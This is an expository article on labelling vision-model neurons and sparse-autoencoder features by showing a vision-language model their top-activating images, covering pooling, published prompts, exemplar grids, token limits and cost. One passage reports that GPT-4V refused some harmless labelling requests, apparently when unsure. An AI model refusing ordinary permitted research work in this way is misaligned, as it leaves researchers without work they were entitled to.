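# Labelling vision neurons and sparse-autoencoder features by showing a vision-language model their top-activating images

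## Units, dictionary features and the images that activate them

Labelling the internal units of a vision model means writing a short description of what each one responds to, such as "striped fabric" or "front of a car". In a common automatic method, researchers run a large collection of images through the model, record how strongly one unit reacts to each image, and keep the few with the strongest reactions. They then ask a second model, which accepts images and answers in text, what those images have in common. The answer becomes the unit's label.

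The subject model is the model under study, and the labeller is the model that writes the label. A unit is anything inside the subject model that yields one number for an image or part of an image. Automation is appealing mostly because it saves labour. A single model can hold many thousands of units, and studying them by hand is slow. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on the insides of image classifiers, mentions thousands of hours spent on individual neurons.

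### What a neuron computes

A neuron is the simplest unit. It takes the outputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ of the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results together with a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero:

$$a = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

Training sets the weights. Activity in an earlier neuron raises this neuron's activation if the weight between them is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. In an image model, the same calculation runs at many positions, so one neuron produces a map of activations for each image.

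Some of these neurons are easy to describe. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, Olah and colleagues found neurons that respond to curved boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at its own orientation, and a unit in a later layer that responds to dogs' heads from any angle. They gave seven arguments that the curve neurons detect curves. One was that the photographs that most activate each neuron reliably show curves at the expected orientation. Others came from artificial test images, from rotating the photographs, and from reading the network's weights. Labelling from top images uses only the first kind of evidence.

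Other neurons are hard to describe. InceptionV1 also contains one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When Olah and colleagues generated images to excite it as much as possible, they got whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so it is not responding to some subtle likeness between cats and cars. Neurons like this, which respond to several unrelated things, are called polysemantic. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar neuron in CLIP, a widely used image-and-text model, that fires for objects ranging from cellphones to rulers. If a labeller has to say what such a neuron's top images have in common, there may be no true answer.

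The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a layer represents more properties of the input than it has neurons. Two neurons have room for only two perpendicular directions, so a third property has to overlap with the others. The overlap does little harm if the properties rarely occur together. A neuron can also respond to unrelated properties when there is room for all of them. If a network stores "cat" as the direction (1, 1) and "car" as (1, −1), the two directions are perpendicular, yet the first neuron responds to both cats and cars. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory, and add that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also treats superposition in language models as an unproven hypothesis. Under either explanation, the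 directions worth labelling need not line up with single neurons.

### Sparse autoencoders and dictionary features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that looks for such directions. It takes an activation vector from the subject model and rewrites it as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. In the TopK version, which Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, use for vision models, two equations define it. The encoder turns the activation vector $z$ into a sparse code:

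$$f(z) = \mathrm{TopK}(zW_{\mathrm{enc}} + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

The decoder rebuilds the original vector from that code:

$$\mathrm{SAE}(z) = f(z)W_{\mathrm{dec}} + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

TopK keeps the $K$ largest numbers in its input and sets the rest to zero. With $K = 2$ and a dictionary of five entries, an input of (0.2, 3.0, −1.0, 1.5, 0.9) becomes (0, 3.0, 0, 1.5, 0), and the reconstruction is 3.0 times the second row of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ plus 1.5 times the fourth row, plus the constant. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the constants $b$ until the reconstruction is close to the original. Since only $K$ entries can be active at once, the SAE reconstructs inputs best when each entry stands for something that recurs in the data.

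A dictionary feature is one of those entries. Its direction is a row of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, and its activation on a given input is the matching number in $f(z)$. Training doesn't specify what the features should mean, so they have no names, and there are thousands of them. Ferrando and colleagues trained dictionaries of 8,192 features on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs; in one of these, 7,690 features were alive, meaning they fired at least once. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) used 24,576 features in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*. One of their features, from CLIP, fires on Rio de Janeiro's cityscape, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana Beach, but not on Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. Another fires on car accidents, plane crashes and cartoons of crashes.

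Pach and colleagues tested whether dictionary features are cleaner than neurons. For each unit, they used a separate vision model to measure the similarity of each pair of images, then averaged over all pairs, giving more weight to pairs in which both images activate the unit strongly. A unit that fires only for koalas scores high. Even when the dictionary was no larger than the original layer, about 90% of its features scored better than the original neurons. When people chose which of two image sets was more focused on a single concept, they agreed with the score 82.8% of the time.

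In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) compared several standard measures of SAE quality, including this similarity score, with a test of how well a written explanation predicts a feature's activations. The measures correlated neither with one another nor with the test. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which SAEs whose directions had barely changed from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations. A dictionary feature is therefore better thought of as a candidate for a clean unit, and some of the thousands in a dictionary may have no short, correct label.

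### From an image set to exemplars

A unit's exemplars are the images shown to the labeller because they activate the unit strongly. Finding them takes a little more than sorting images by activation, because most current vision models produce many activations per unit for each image. A vision transformer, the usual design, cuts the image into small square patches and computes an activation vector for each. The vision part of Google's Gemma 3 produces 4,096 such vectors per image, and InternVL3's produces 256. Each vector passes through the SAE, so a dictionary feature has 4,096 activations per image in Gemma 3 and 256 in InternVL3.

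Pooling reduces these to one score. Ferrando and colleagues write the score of feature $i$ on image $I$ as

$$S^{i,I} = g\big(f_i(m_{\mathrm{sub}}(I))\big)$$

where $m_{\mathrm{sub}}$ is the subject model and $g$ is the pooling function, typically the mean over all positions. They compute the score for every image in the set, sort from highest to lowest and keep the top $k$, with $k = 5$ in their experiments. (This $k$ counts images and has nothing to do with the $K$ in TopK.)

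The obvious alternative to the mean is the maximum, and the choice can change which images the labeller gets. Take four images of four patches each, and a feature that responds to stripes:

| Image | Patch activations | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street with a small zebra crossing | 8, 0, 0, 0 | 2.0 | 8 |
| Faintly striped wallpaper | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 3 |
| Zebra in grass | 5, 4, 1, 0 | 2.5 | 5 |
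| Brick wall | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

With $k = 2$, mean pooling selects the wallpaper and the zebra. Maximum pooling selects the street and the zebra and ranks the wallpaper third. Mean pooling favours images where the feature is active over a large area, while maximum pooling favours images with one strong activation, however small the spot.

The gap widens with the number of patches. An activation of 8 on one patch out of 4,096 averages about 0.002, so an image with an activation of 0.01 on every patch would have a mean five times higher and rank above it. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that TopK features in early layers often fire on only a few patches, sometimes just one. Maximum pooling would find such images, but the labeller would still have to guess which part of the image activated the feature. The same paper therefore shows the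 most active patches instead of whole images. Ferrando and colleagues keep the whole image and either black out the inactive patches or overlay a heatmap of the activations.

Pooling methods vary, even within a single project. Chiaburu and colleagues use the maximum over patches to get one code per image for their quality measures, but the average over patches to pick each feature's ten top images. Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, use only the CLS token instead of pooling. This token is an extra vector that many vision transformers compute for the image as a whole, so it gives one activation per image but no record of where in the image the activation came from. Hoang, Vu and Thai (2024), in *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery*, use a threshold instead of a fixed $k$. Their exemplar set contains all images whose activation is at least $\mu$,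 so different units can have different numbers of exemplars.

The top-activating images also depend on what the image set contains. Stevens and colleagues looked for a counterpart to CLIP's Brazil feature in DINOv2, a vision model trained without text, and found a feature that fired on their Brazilian pictures. Its strongest ImageNet examples were lamps, so someone with only the Brazilian pictures would have given it the wrong name. The highest-ranked images can also mislead. Meissen and colleagues describe a feature for weakly stained tissue in microscope images that may fire hardest on empty slides, which are low in stain but show no tissue.

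A visible pattern among the top-activating images is weak evidence about how the model represents anything. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 language-model study by Bolukbasi and others, in which the top examples for randomly chosen directions formed coherent patterns about as often as those for trained neurons.

### How a vision-language model takes in images

The labeller is a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) describes most such models as having three parts: a vision encoder, a large language model, and a small bridge between them. In LLaVA, an openly available example, the encoder is taken from CLIP and converts the image into a series of vectors. The bridge projects each vector into the space in which the language model represents words.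 The language model then receives the projected vectors, called image tokens, in one sequence with the tokens of the written question, and produces its answer from the whole sequence.

An image token is one of the pieces into which the model divides a picture, and it takes up space in the input much as a piece of a word does. Five exemplars sent separately become five runs of image tokens, placed before or after the question. Tiling them into one picture, called an exemplar grid, makes them share the tokens of a single image, and models limit how many tokens an image can have. Either way, all the exemplars are in the input when the model starts to write.

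The subject model and the labeller can overlap. Ferrando and colleagues study the vision encoder of Gemma 3 and use the full Gemma 3, which contains that encoder, to write the labels.

### Naming units before and after vision-language models

Earlier methods each restricted the possible labels in some way. Network Dissection (David Bau and colleagues, 2017) compared the map of a neuron's activations with annotations marking where known concepts appear in the images, and labelled the neuron with a concept that matched well. It could find only concepts that someone had annotated. MILAN (Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) generated free-form descriptions, but its captioning model had to learn from a purpose-built collection of human descriptions, and a new domain could require a new collection. Other methods used CLIP, which places images and texts in a shared space where a picture lies close to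 a phrase that fits it. They matched a unit's top images against a list of candidate terms, such as the 20,000 most common English words. Describe-and-Dissect (2024) needed no such list. It used a vision-language model to caption each top image separately, then a language model to combine the captions into one description.

Showing all the exemplars to one model seemed likely to remove all these restrictions. Hoang and colleagues gave GPT-4V a grid of shrunken exemplars. They stress that their method needs no training or annotated concepts and produces open-ended answers. They also expected it to improve whenever the underlying models did, whereas a captioner like MILAN's would need new data.

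Showing the model all the images together has another advantage over captioning them one at a time. Suppose a feature responds to branches, and its exemplars show birds perched on them. Separate captions might describe the birds' species, colours and poses but omit the branches, and a later summary could not recover that detail. A model given all the images at once can at least check each candidate label against every image. But if every image contains both a bird and a branch, comparing them cannot show which of the two the feature responds to.

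What would make the label right? Hoang and colleagues define the target as a probability. Draw one image at random from those that contain the concept $c$ and another from those that do not, and call them $X_1$ and $X_2$. The best label for a unit with activation $f$ is the concept that maximises

$$\Pr[f(X_1) > f(X_2)]$$

A useless label scores about 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. The labeller proposes a concept from a handful of top-ranked images without calculating this score, which is defined over all images, with and without the concept.

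## Published labelling runs, from single neurons to SAE dictionaries

Nobody can calculate that probability for every possible concept, because there is no complete list of concepts and no record of which ones each image contains. Hoang and colleagues therefore used GPT-4V, OpenAI's 2023 vision-language model, for the search. Later teams did much the same with other labellers, images and instructions.

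### Thirty-six images in one picture

Hoang and colleagues start with the 50 images that activate a neuron most, but GPT-4V sees only 36 of them. These are the 36 that look most alike to CLIP. Write $E$ for the 50 images and $h(u)$ for the vector that CLIP's image encoder produces for image $u$. The chosen set is

$$S^* = \underset{S \subset E,\ |S| = 36}{\arg\min}\ \max_{u,v \in S} \lVert h(u) - h(v) \rVert_2$$

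In words, it is the set of 36 whose least similar pair is as similar as possible.

Hoang and colleagues added this filter because some of a polysemantic neuron's top images can share a concept even when the whole set does not. How well it works depends on how many images it can discard. With 50 candidates, it keeps 36 and discards 14. If a neuron's candidates are 40 cats and 10 cars, the grid can be all cats, but if they are 25 and 25, it must include at least 11 of each. For a larger image collection, they drew the 36 from the top 100, so a neuron split evenly between cats and cars could yield a grid with no cars. That grid would be easy for GPT-4V to label, but the label would leave out half of what activates the neuron.

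The next step is to shrink the 36 images and tile them into one exemplar grid. Sending them separately would have cost far more, and most vision-language models at the time accepted only one image. It was also unclear how well GPT-4V could handle dozens of images at once, while earlier work by Dunlap and others had obtained sensible answers from similar condensed pictures. These are good practical reasons for using a grid, but they don't show that a shrunken image is as easy to read as a full-sized one.

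In early trials, GPT-4V often gave answers that would fit almost any set of pictures, such as "a variety of objects in different settings". The usual remedy is to put worked examples in the prompt, but each example would have needed its own picture, which would have raised the cost again. Hoang and colleagues instead listed the useless answers from their trials in the prompt as examples of what not to write. They say this helped somewhat but give no figure.

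GPT-4V also refused some requests. OpenAI had trained it to reject certain prompts, and Hoang and colleagues did not know exactly what triggered a refusal. They noticed that refusals tended to happen when the grid had no single recognisable theme, and guessed that the model refuses when it is unsure. This was another reason for the filter, since a more uniform grid should produce fewer refusals. If the guess is right, a refusal suggests that the neuron's top images have nothing obvious in common.

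### What GPT-4V made of 512 CLIP neurons

Hoang and colleagues checked the method on neurons whose meaning was already known, and also ran it on a version of CLIP built on ResNet-50, a convolutional network. They labelled the first 512 of the 2,048 neurons in the last layer of its backbone, using one million images from LAION-400M, a collection of captioned pictures from the web.

MILAN, the older captioning method, labelled 168 of the same 512 neurons, about a third, simply as "text". GPT-4V's labels for these 168 neurons were more specific, often naming the particular word a neuron responds to or the kind of source the text came from, such as video games. Across all 512 labels, MILAN used the word "text" more than 175 times and GPT-4V about 50 times. GPT-4V's labels also contained more distinct words and more words that occurred only once. For example, GPT-4V labelled one neuron "nfl team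 merchandise".

Many of these labels are plausibly better than "text", but their variety is weak evidence of accuracy, since a labeller that wrote random nouns would also have a large vocabulary. The filter may also account for some of the detail. Suppose a neuron responds to any printed text, and 40 of its top 100 images are video-game covers. Because the covers have similar CLIP embeddings, the 36 images in the grid could all be game covers. The label "video game text" would then fit the grid but be too narrow for the neuron.

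Refusals also passed the filter. In a separate test, Hoang and colleagues scored every label from 0 to 1, and every neuron that scored exactly zero was one that GPT-4V had refused to label. Counting a refusal as zero treats it as the worst possible label, although refusing might be the best answer for a neuron that has no single theme.

### Five masked images per dictionary feature

Labelling a whole SAE dictionary takes much more work. In *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 131,072 features on a middle-to-late layer of LLaVA-NeXT-8B, which is itself a vision-language model. Their labeller was LLaVA-OV-72B, a larger open model from the same family.

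One published run put 46,684 images through the subject model and, for each feature, kept the five with the highest mean activation over 576 image positions. It then blacked out the patches where the feature was inactive, so the labeller saw five mostly dark images with a few visible regions.

The prompt tells the labeller that it is a "meticulous AI researcher" investigating a neuron, though the unit is actually a dictionary feature. The labeller should describe only the visible regions, briefly and without interpretation; the sample answers include "mesh-like structures". If it finds no meaningful pattern, or only a few scattered spots, it should reply that it is unable to produce a description.

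Even so, the answers were often wordy, so a smaller language model, Llama 3.1 8B, cut each one down to a phrase. "The feature activates on the train tracks" became "Train tracks". This step can lose information. In one of the shortening prompt's worked examples, the description attributes the activation to Honda vehicles or the Honda logo, but the sample answer is just "Honda vehicles". This teaches the smaller model to leave out the second possibility, although a researcher would want to know whether the feature responds to the car or to the badge on it.

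Zhang and colleagues report results for 5,000 features, slightly under 4% of the dictionary. Limits on computing and storage also kept the image collection small, and the researchers warn that they may have mistaken some working features for inactive ones. The collection had only about one image for every three features in the dictionary, so a feature for something rare may have had fewer than five good examples. The rest of its top five would then be images that activated it weakly.

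Another of their experiments suggests that labels based on images can also miss part of what a feature represents. They forced single features to a high activation while the subject model was writing. A feature whose top images showed chairs led the model to write about a chairman, and one for eating led to a story about greed. Perhaps these features cover words as well as objects, which photographs alone would not reveal. Of 100 object features they tried, only 11 changed the model's output at all.

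### Rising activation in an image generator

In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) labelled features in SDXL Turbo, a text-to-image model, using the model's own images as exemplars. They generated images from 50,000 captions and recorded which of the 5,120 features in each dictionary were active during generation.

Their labeller, GPT-4o, received much more than the top images:

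- five images for which the feature was inactive
- nine images in order of rising activation, from 10% to 90% of the maximum
- copies of those nine with a white mask over the regions where the feature was inactive
- the five images with the strongest activation
- masked copies of those five

That makes 33 pictures per feature, although they describe the procedure elsewhere with only four images of increasing activation. The prompt refers to the nine images as a row, so GPT-4o may have received each group as a single strip.

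Surkov and colleagues prompt GPT-4o to act as an experienced interpretability researcher and tell it that a feature may stand for an object, a pattern, a concept or a position in the image. They also tell it that some images may not fit, and that the most strongly activating ones should give the clearest clues. GPT-4o first writes up to 400 words of reasoning about what appears in the activating images and is missing from the unrelated ones, then gives a label of at most 15 words.

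Surkov and colleagues trained SAEs on four parts of the generator but labelled the features of only one, which largely controls the composition of the picture. GPT-4o's labels for the others were unsatisfactory. They attribute this to the subtler effects of those features, which also seem to be harder to name. Some, for instance, were active on the left part of faces or along the image border. Even when a labeller is shown the right region, it may not identify position as what the feature responds to.

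For the part they labelled, they print the labels of the first ten and last ten features in the dictionary. Training starts from random values, so a feature's number is unrelated to its quality, and the 20 labels are close to a random sample. Most are clear and believable, such as "Indoor plants and greenery", "Eyewear: glasses and sunglasses" and "Yarn and Knitting Textiles". A few are vague, like "Concept of containment or organized enclosure" and "Handling or manipulating various objects". The second is close to the empty answers that Hoang and colleagues tried to ban.

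### Worked examples for neurons in LLaVA

In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) labelled single neurons in LLaVA 1.5, which has 352,256 neurons in the layers they studied. For each neuron, they showed GPT-4o five of the top 20 images (numbers 1, 5, 9, 13 and 17). Each image had a dark overlay that was more transparent over patches that activated the neuron more strongly.

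Unlike Hoang and colleagues' prompt, this prompt contains eight worked examples, followed by a request for a single sentence describing what the neuron responds to.

One of two published examples of the overlay's effect is a neuron whose five top photographs all showed rooms. From the plain photographs, GPT-4o concluded that the neuron responded to indoor settings, although "lamps" fit them equally well. With the overlay, GPT-4o answered "lamps".

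### Body parts of insects

The method is harder to apply in specialist fields, because the labeller has to describe details that few people name. Pahuja, Stevens and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Image-Level Morphological Trait Annotation for Organismal Images*, used SAE features to find and describe the body parts that distinguish insect species. Their SAE has 24,576 features and takes DINOv2 activations as input. The images come from BIOSCAN-5M, a large collection of specimen photographs.

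They want descriptions of a species' traits, so the feature is a means to an end and they choose features by comparing species. Let $C_s(z)$ be the number of images of species $s$ in which feature $z$ is strongly active. The feature's share of all strong activations in that species is

$$f_s(z) = \frac{C_s(z)}{\sum_{z'} C_s(z')}$$

They calculate the same share $f_g(z)$ for the whole genus to which the species belongs. They keep a feature for the species if both shares exceed a threshold and $f_s(z)$ is larger than $f_g(z)$. From 1,000 input images, a threshold of 0.003 gave 7,897 descriptions, 0.006 gave 785, and 0.01 gave 20.

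The labeller, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, then receives three images with red boxes around the active regions. For each region, it answers "background" if the box contains mostly background. Otherwise it names the body part and describes its shape, size, colour and texture. Finally, it lists the traits common to all three images. The prompt forbids outside knowledge and limits the whole reply to 200 tokens. Pahuja and colleagues obtained about 80,800 descriptions for 19,100 images of 736 species.

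They also compared a few versions of the procedure, rating 30 descriptions from each on a five-point scale. The raters were authors on the paper. Descriptions from three images with boxes averaged 3.91, against 3.15 for three images without them. Without boxes, the model tended to describe the whole animal from head to legs. Using three boxed images instead of one raised the average only from 3.84 to 3.91. With so few ratings and so much spread among them, that difference would have to be around 0.4 before it was unlikely to be chance.

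A high rating doesn't guarantee a useful description, though. The printed examples include "Thin, elongated, light brown, segmented" for the legs of two different species, *Thymoites guanicae* and *Agyneta straminicola*. (Both are spiders, although the prompt calls every specimen an insect.) The rating guide uses the same phrase as its example of a top-rated description. Pahuja and colleagues selected features that set a species apart from its relatives, but a correct description can leave out what made the feature distinctive.

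### Five choices in the prompts

The four more recent prompts differ on nearly every point that a researcher would have to decide:

| Run and labeller | Role given to the model | Negatives | Activation strength shown | May decline | Length of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, LLaVA-OV-72B | AI researcher | None | No, only the active regions | Yes | Short description, shortened again afterwards |
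| Surkov and colleagues, GPT-4o | Interpretability researcher | Five | Yes, as a rising series | No | Up to 400 words of reasoning, then at most 15 words |
| Xu and colleagues, GPT-4o | None | None | Yes, by how visible each patch is | No | One sentence |
| Pahuja and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-72B | None | None | No, only boxes | Yes, "background" | Under 200 tokens |

**Role.** None of the four teams reports testing whether the role makes a difference. The descriptions that come with it may matter more, because the model can learn from them what kinds of answers are possible, for example that a feature can be "a place on an image".

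Only Surkov and colleagues show the labeller negative examples, which are random images on which the feature is inactive. These can rule out things that nearly all the pictures share, such as a generator's typical style. They will rarely settle whether a feature responds to birds or to the branches under them, because a random image is unlikely to contain either. For that, the labeller would need a picture of a bird without a branch, or a branch without a bird. Pahuja and colleagues compare close relatives when choosing features, but don't show the relatives to the labeller.

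Images arranged by increasing activation strength show the labeller where a feature begins to respond. Suppose a feature's strongest images all show luxury kitchens and its weaker ones show ordinary kitchens. "Luxury kitchens" would seem right from the top five alone, but the full series suggests that the feature responds to kitchens in general, and more strongly to luxury ones. Surkov and colleagues tell GPT-4o to trust the strongest images most, which partly undoes this advantage.

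A labeller that isn't allowed to decline must give a label even when it finds no shared trait, and the vague labels from SDXL Turbo may be examples of this. Pahuja and colleagues show a case where the boxes contained mostly background. Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered that the three regions had no visible traits in common, while the smaller 7B version described a wing and GPT-5 mini described wings, legs and a body. All three models were allowed to decline, so permission alone doesn't ensure that a model will do so when it should. This case doesn't reflect the models' overall quality, since GPT-5 mini had the highest average rating of the three, at 4.04 against 3.58 for the larger Qwen model.

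When a model declines to label a unit, the cause may be the unit or the labeller. In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) labelled SAE features from Qwen2.5-VL-7B using masked images. When they asked a vision-language model directly for the concept the images shared, it produced a valid summary for 66.4% of features at layer 5. The share rose to 98.8% when Qwen3-VL-8B described each masked image separately and Qwen3-30B, a larger text-only model, summarised the descriptions.

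For roughly a third of the features, the direct method failed but the split method returned an answer. Liao and colleagues conclude that current models are unreliable at comparing several masked images at once. That is plausible, but a valid summary may still be incorrect. Some features probably have no common concept, and a text model given five short descriptions can nearly always find a phrase that covers them. The split method's 98.8% rate could mean that it labels more features correctly, or that it too rarely declines to give a label.

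Some teams screen out unpromising units before labelling. *NeuronEye* (2026), a method for visual reasoning, discards dictionary features that fire on too few distinct images, then uses an external model to give each remaining feature a short label. This saves work and avoids some bad labels, but it also makes the share of successfully labelled features look higher because the hardest cases are no longer counted.

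A short label is easy to search and test, but the model has to choose one interpretation even when the images support several. A longer label can record the uncertainty, as in "Honda vehicles or the Honda logo". Surkov and colleagues ask for the reasoning before the label, which gives some of both benefits if the reasoning is saved.

### Chosen examples and missing comparisons

The table can't show which prompt works best, because the runs differ in too many other ways. Surkov and colleagues used a different labeller, subject model, image collection and prompt from Zhang and colleagues. If their labels look better, any of these differences could be the reason. To find out what negatives contribute, for example, a team would have to label the same units with and without them and change nothing else.

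Most of the examples in such papers are also hand-picked. Zhang and colleagues explain that they found their emotion features by taking a picture that expressed the emotion and listing the 30 to 100 features most active on it. They skipped some of the strongest, which tended to respond to simple colours and shapes, labelled the rest, and picked out the ones they wanted by hand. This is a sensible way to find a feature for happiness, but it gives little evidence of how many of the 131,072 features would get an equally convincing label. The first and last ten labels that Surkov and colleagues print are better evidence, though 20 labels is a small sample and readers cannot check most of them against the images.

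Xu and colleagues made a comparison that would also have been useful in the other runs. They had GPT-4o label neurons a second time from five images drawn at random from the whole collection, then measured how well each label predicted where the neuron would be active in other highly activating images. For neurons that respond mainly to images, the average correlation was 0.160 for labels from top images and 0.140 for labels from random ones. The random images still carried the overlay, so they provided some information, and a broad label such as "people" will match many active regions by chance. Even so, choosing the top images, which all these methods depend on, improved the score by only 0.02.

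## Resolution and cost by calculation

Before labelling anything, a team can use model providers' published limits and prices to calculate how many pixels of each exemplar will reach the labeller and roughly how much it will cost to label a whole dictionary. The calculation differs between providers.

### What a grid leaves of each exemplar

Meissen and colleagues designed their exemplar grids to fit the image limits of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They report that GPT-4.1 divides an image into 32-by-32-pixel patches, turns each patch into one image token and accepts at most 1,536 tokens per image. At the detail setting they chose, OpenAI also shrinks any image whose longer side exceeds 2,048 pixels or whose shorter side exceeds 768.

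A grid of eight columns and three rows, with exemplars 256 pixels square, fits these limits exactly. It measures 8 × 256 = 2,048 pixels by 3 × 256 = 768 pixels and contains 64 × 24 = 1,536 patches. Each of the 24 exemplars keeps its full resolution and gets 64 tokens.

Thirty-six exemplars, the number Hoang and colleagues used, fit in a six-by-six grid. At 256 pixels per side for each exemplar, the grid is 1,536 pixels square. OpenAI limits the shorter side to 768 pixels, so it shrinks the grid to 768 by 768. Each exemplar is then 128 pixels square and takes 16 tokens, and the whole grid uses only 576 of the 1,536 tokens available.

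The square shape is what wastes them. For $c$ columns and $r$ rows of 256-pixel exemplars, with at least as many columns as rows, the side of each exemplar after shrinking is

$$s = \min\left(256,\ \frac{2048}{c},\ \frac{768}{r}\right)$$

and it gets about $(s/32)^2$ tokens. Nine columns and four rows also hold 36 exemplars, but leave each one 192 pixels and 36 tokens. That is more than twice as many tokens for the same 36 pictures. Twelve columns and three rows are slightly worse, at 171 pixels and 28 tokens.

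Suppose the unit responds to lamps, and the lamp fills a sixteenth of a photograph of a room. In a 256-pixel exemplar, the lamp is 64 pixels square and fills four tokens. In a 128-pixel exemplar, it is 32 pixels square and fills one token if it lines up with a patch. Usually it will straddle several patches, and each of their tokens will also cover some of the wall behind it.

A token is a long vector that can record several properties of its patch, so one token may be enough to identify a lamp. Only an experiment can show whether a given labeller can do this. The calculation does show when resizing has removed detail that no labeller can recover.

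The loss looks worse when the exemplars are compared with the subject model's input. According to Ferrando and colleagues, Gemma 3's vision encoder takes images at 896 by 896 pixels and divides them into 64 by 64 positions, each 14 pixels wide. If the same image is shrunk to 128 pixels, each position is only 2 pixels wide. InternVL3's encoder is coarser, with 16 by 16 positions on a 448-pixel image, so each position would still be 8 pixels wide at the smaller size. A dictionary feature that depends on fine texture at a single position in Gemma 3 could therefore be impossible to label from a six-by-six grid, however good the labeller is.

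### How OpenAI counts GPT-4.1's tokens

OpenAI's guide to image inputs gives the same pixel limits for GPT-4.1 but counts tokens differently. An image uses 85 tokens, plus 170 for each 512-pixel square needed to cover it. The guide uses 32-pixel patches for other models, including the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, and Meissen and colleagues may have applied the mini model's rule to GPT-4.1.

The correction is small for grids. The eight-by-three grid takes eight squares, or 85 + 8 × 170 = 1,445 tokens, which is 60 per exemplar instead of 64. The six-by-six grid takes four squares, or 765 tokens, which is 21 per exemplar instead of 16. The exemplars are still 256 pixels wide in the first grid and 128 in the second, so the conclusion about lost detail still holds.

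The correction is large for separate images. A single 256-pixel picture occupies a square by itself and uses 255 tokens. Sending 24 of them separately uses 6,120 tokens, over four times as many as the grid, without increasing the resolution of any picture. Under the patch rule, the two methods would have used the same number of tokens.

### Limits of late-2026 labellers

Newer models shrink grids much less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra accepts up to 2,500 patches of 32 × 32 pixels at its "high" setting. The six-by-six grid needs 48 × 48 = 2,304 patches, so it isn't shrunk and each exemplar stays 256 pixels wide. OpenAI multiplies the patch count by 1.2 only for billing, so the grid is charged as 2,765 tokens.

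GPT-6 Astra also has an "original" setting, which does not resize images and rejects any that need more than 30,000 patches. A grid of 36 exemplars at 896 pixels each, the size at which Gemma 3 sees them, needs 28,224 patches, just under the limit. It would use 33,869 tokens, about 12 times as many as the same grid at 256 pixels. "Original" is now the default, so a researcher who does not choose a setting may get a large bill for an oversized grid that would previously have been blurred.

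Anthropic's Claude processes images in patches of 28 by 28 pixels. Anthropic's *Vision* gives the limits for Claude 4.7 and later models as 4,784 tokens and 2,576 pixels on the longer side, and for older models as 1,568 tokens and 1,568 pixels. According to Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, Claude resizes an image to the largest size that keeps its proportions and satisfies both limits, then adds blank padding up to the next multiple of 28 pixels.

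The six-by-six grid takes 55 × 55 = 3,025 tokens, and the newer models process it at full size. Older models reduce it to 1,092 pixels square, which leaves each exemplar 182 pixels square. On those models, the eight-by-three grid exceeds the limit on the longer side instead and is reduced to 1,568 by 588 pixels, which leaves each exemplar 196 pixels square. Anthropic warns that Claude can make mistakes on images under 200 pixels. Both exemplar sizes are below that threshold, though Anthropic doesn't specify whether the warning covers small pictures inside a larger one.

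Google's *Media resolution* lists a token allowance per image for Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 models of roughly 280 at the lowest setting, 1,120 by default and 2,240 at the highest. At the default setting, a grid of 36 exemplars therefore has about 31 tokens per exemplar. Google doesn't publish the corresponding image size in pixels, so the side length of each exemplar is unknown.

| Labeller | 24 exemplars, 8 by 3 | 36 exemplars, 6 by 6 | Tokens for a sixteenth of an exemplar, 6 by 6 |
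|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, patch rule | 256 pixels, 64 tokens | 128 pixels, 16 tokens | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra, "high", before the multiplier | 256 pixels, 64 tokens | 256 pixels, 64 tokens | 4 |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 256 pixels, 86 tokens | 256 pixels, 84 tokens | 5 |
| Older Claude models | 196 pixels, 49 tokens | 182 pixels, 42 tokens | 3 |
| Gemini 3 and 4, default | 47 tokens | 31 tokens | 2 |

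Pixels are a safer basis than tokens for comparing the rows, because one company's token may hold less information than another's.

When 256-pixel exemplars are placed side by side in a grid, some of Claude's patches cross the border between two exemplars and mix their contents in one token, because 256 is not a multiple of 28. Exemplars of 252 pixels avoid this. They also cost less when sent singly, since each takes 81 tokens (9 × 9) instead of 100 (10 × 10).

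### The price of a dictionary

The cost of labelling $F$ features is

$$C = F\,\big[\,p_{\mathrm{in}}\,(T_{\mathrm{prompt}} + T_{\mathrm{images}}) + p_{\mathrm{out}}\,T_{\mathrm{answer}}\,\big]$$

where each $T$ is a number of tokens per feature, and $p_{\mathrm{in}}$ and $p_{\mathrm{out}}$ are the prices of one input token and one output token.

Zhang and colleagues trained a dictionary of 131,072 features. If the labeller sees two eight-by-three grids per feature, one of exemplars and one of negatives, the patch rule gives 3,072 image tokens per feature and about 403 million in total. A 200-token prompt per feature adds 26 million. A 100-token answer adds only 13 million, but providers typically charge about five times as much per output token as per input token.

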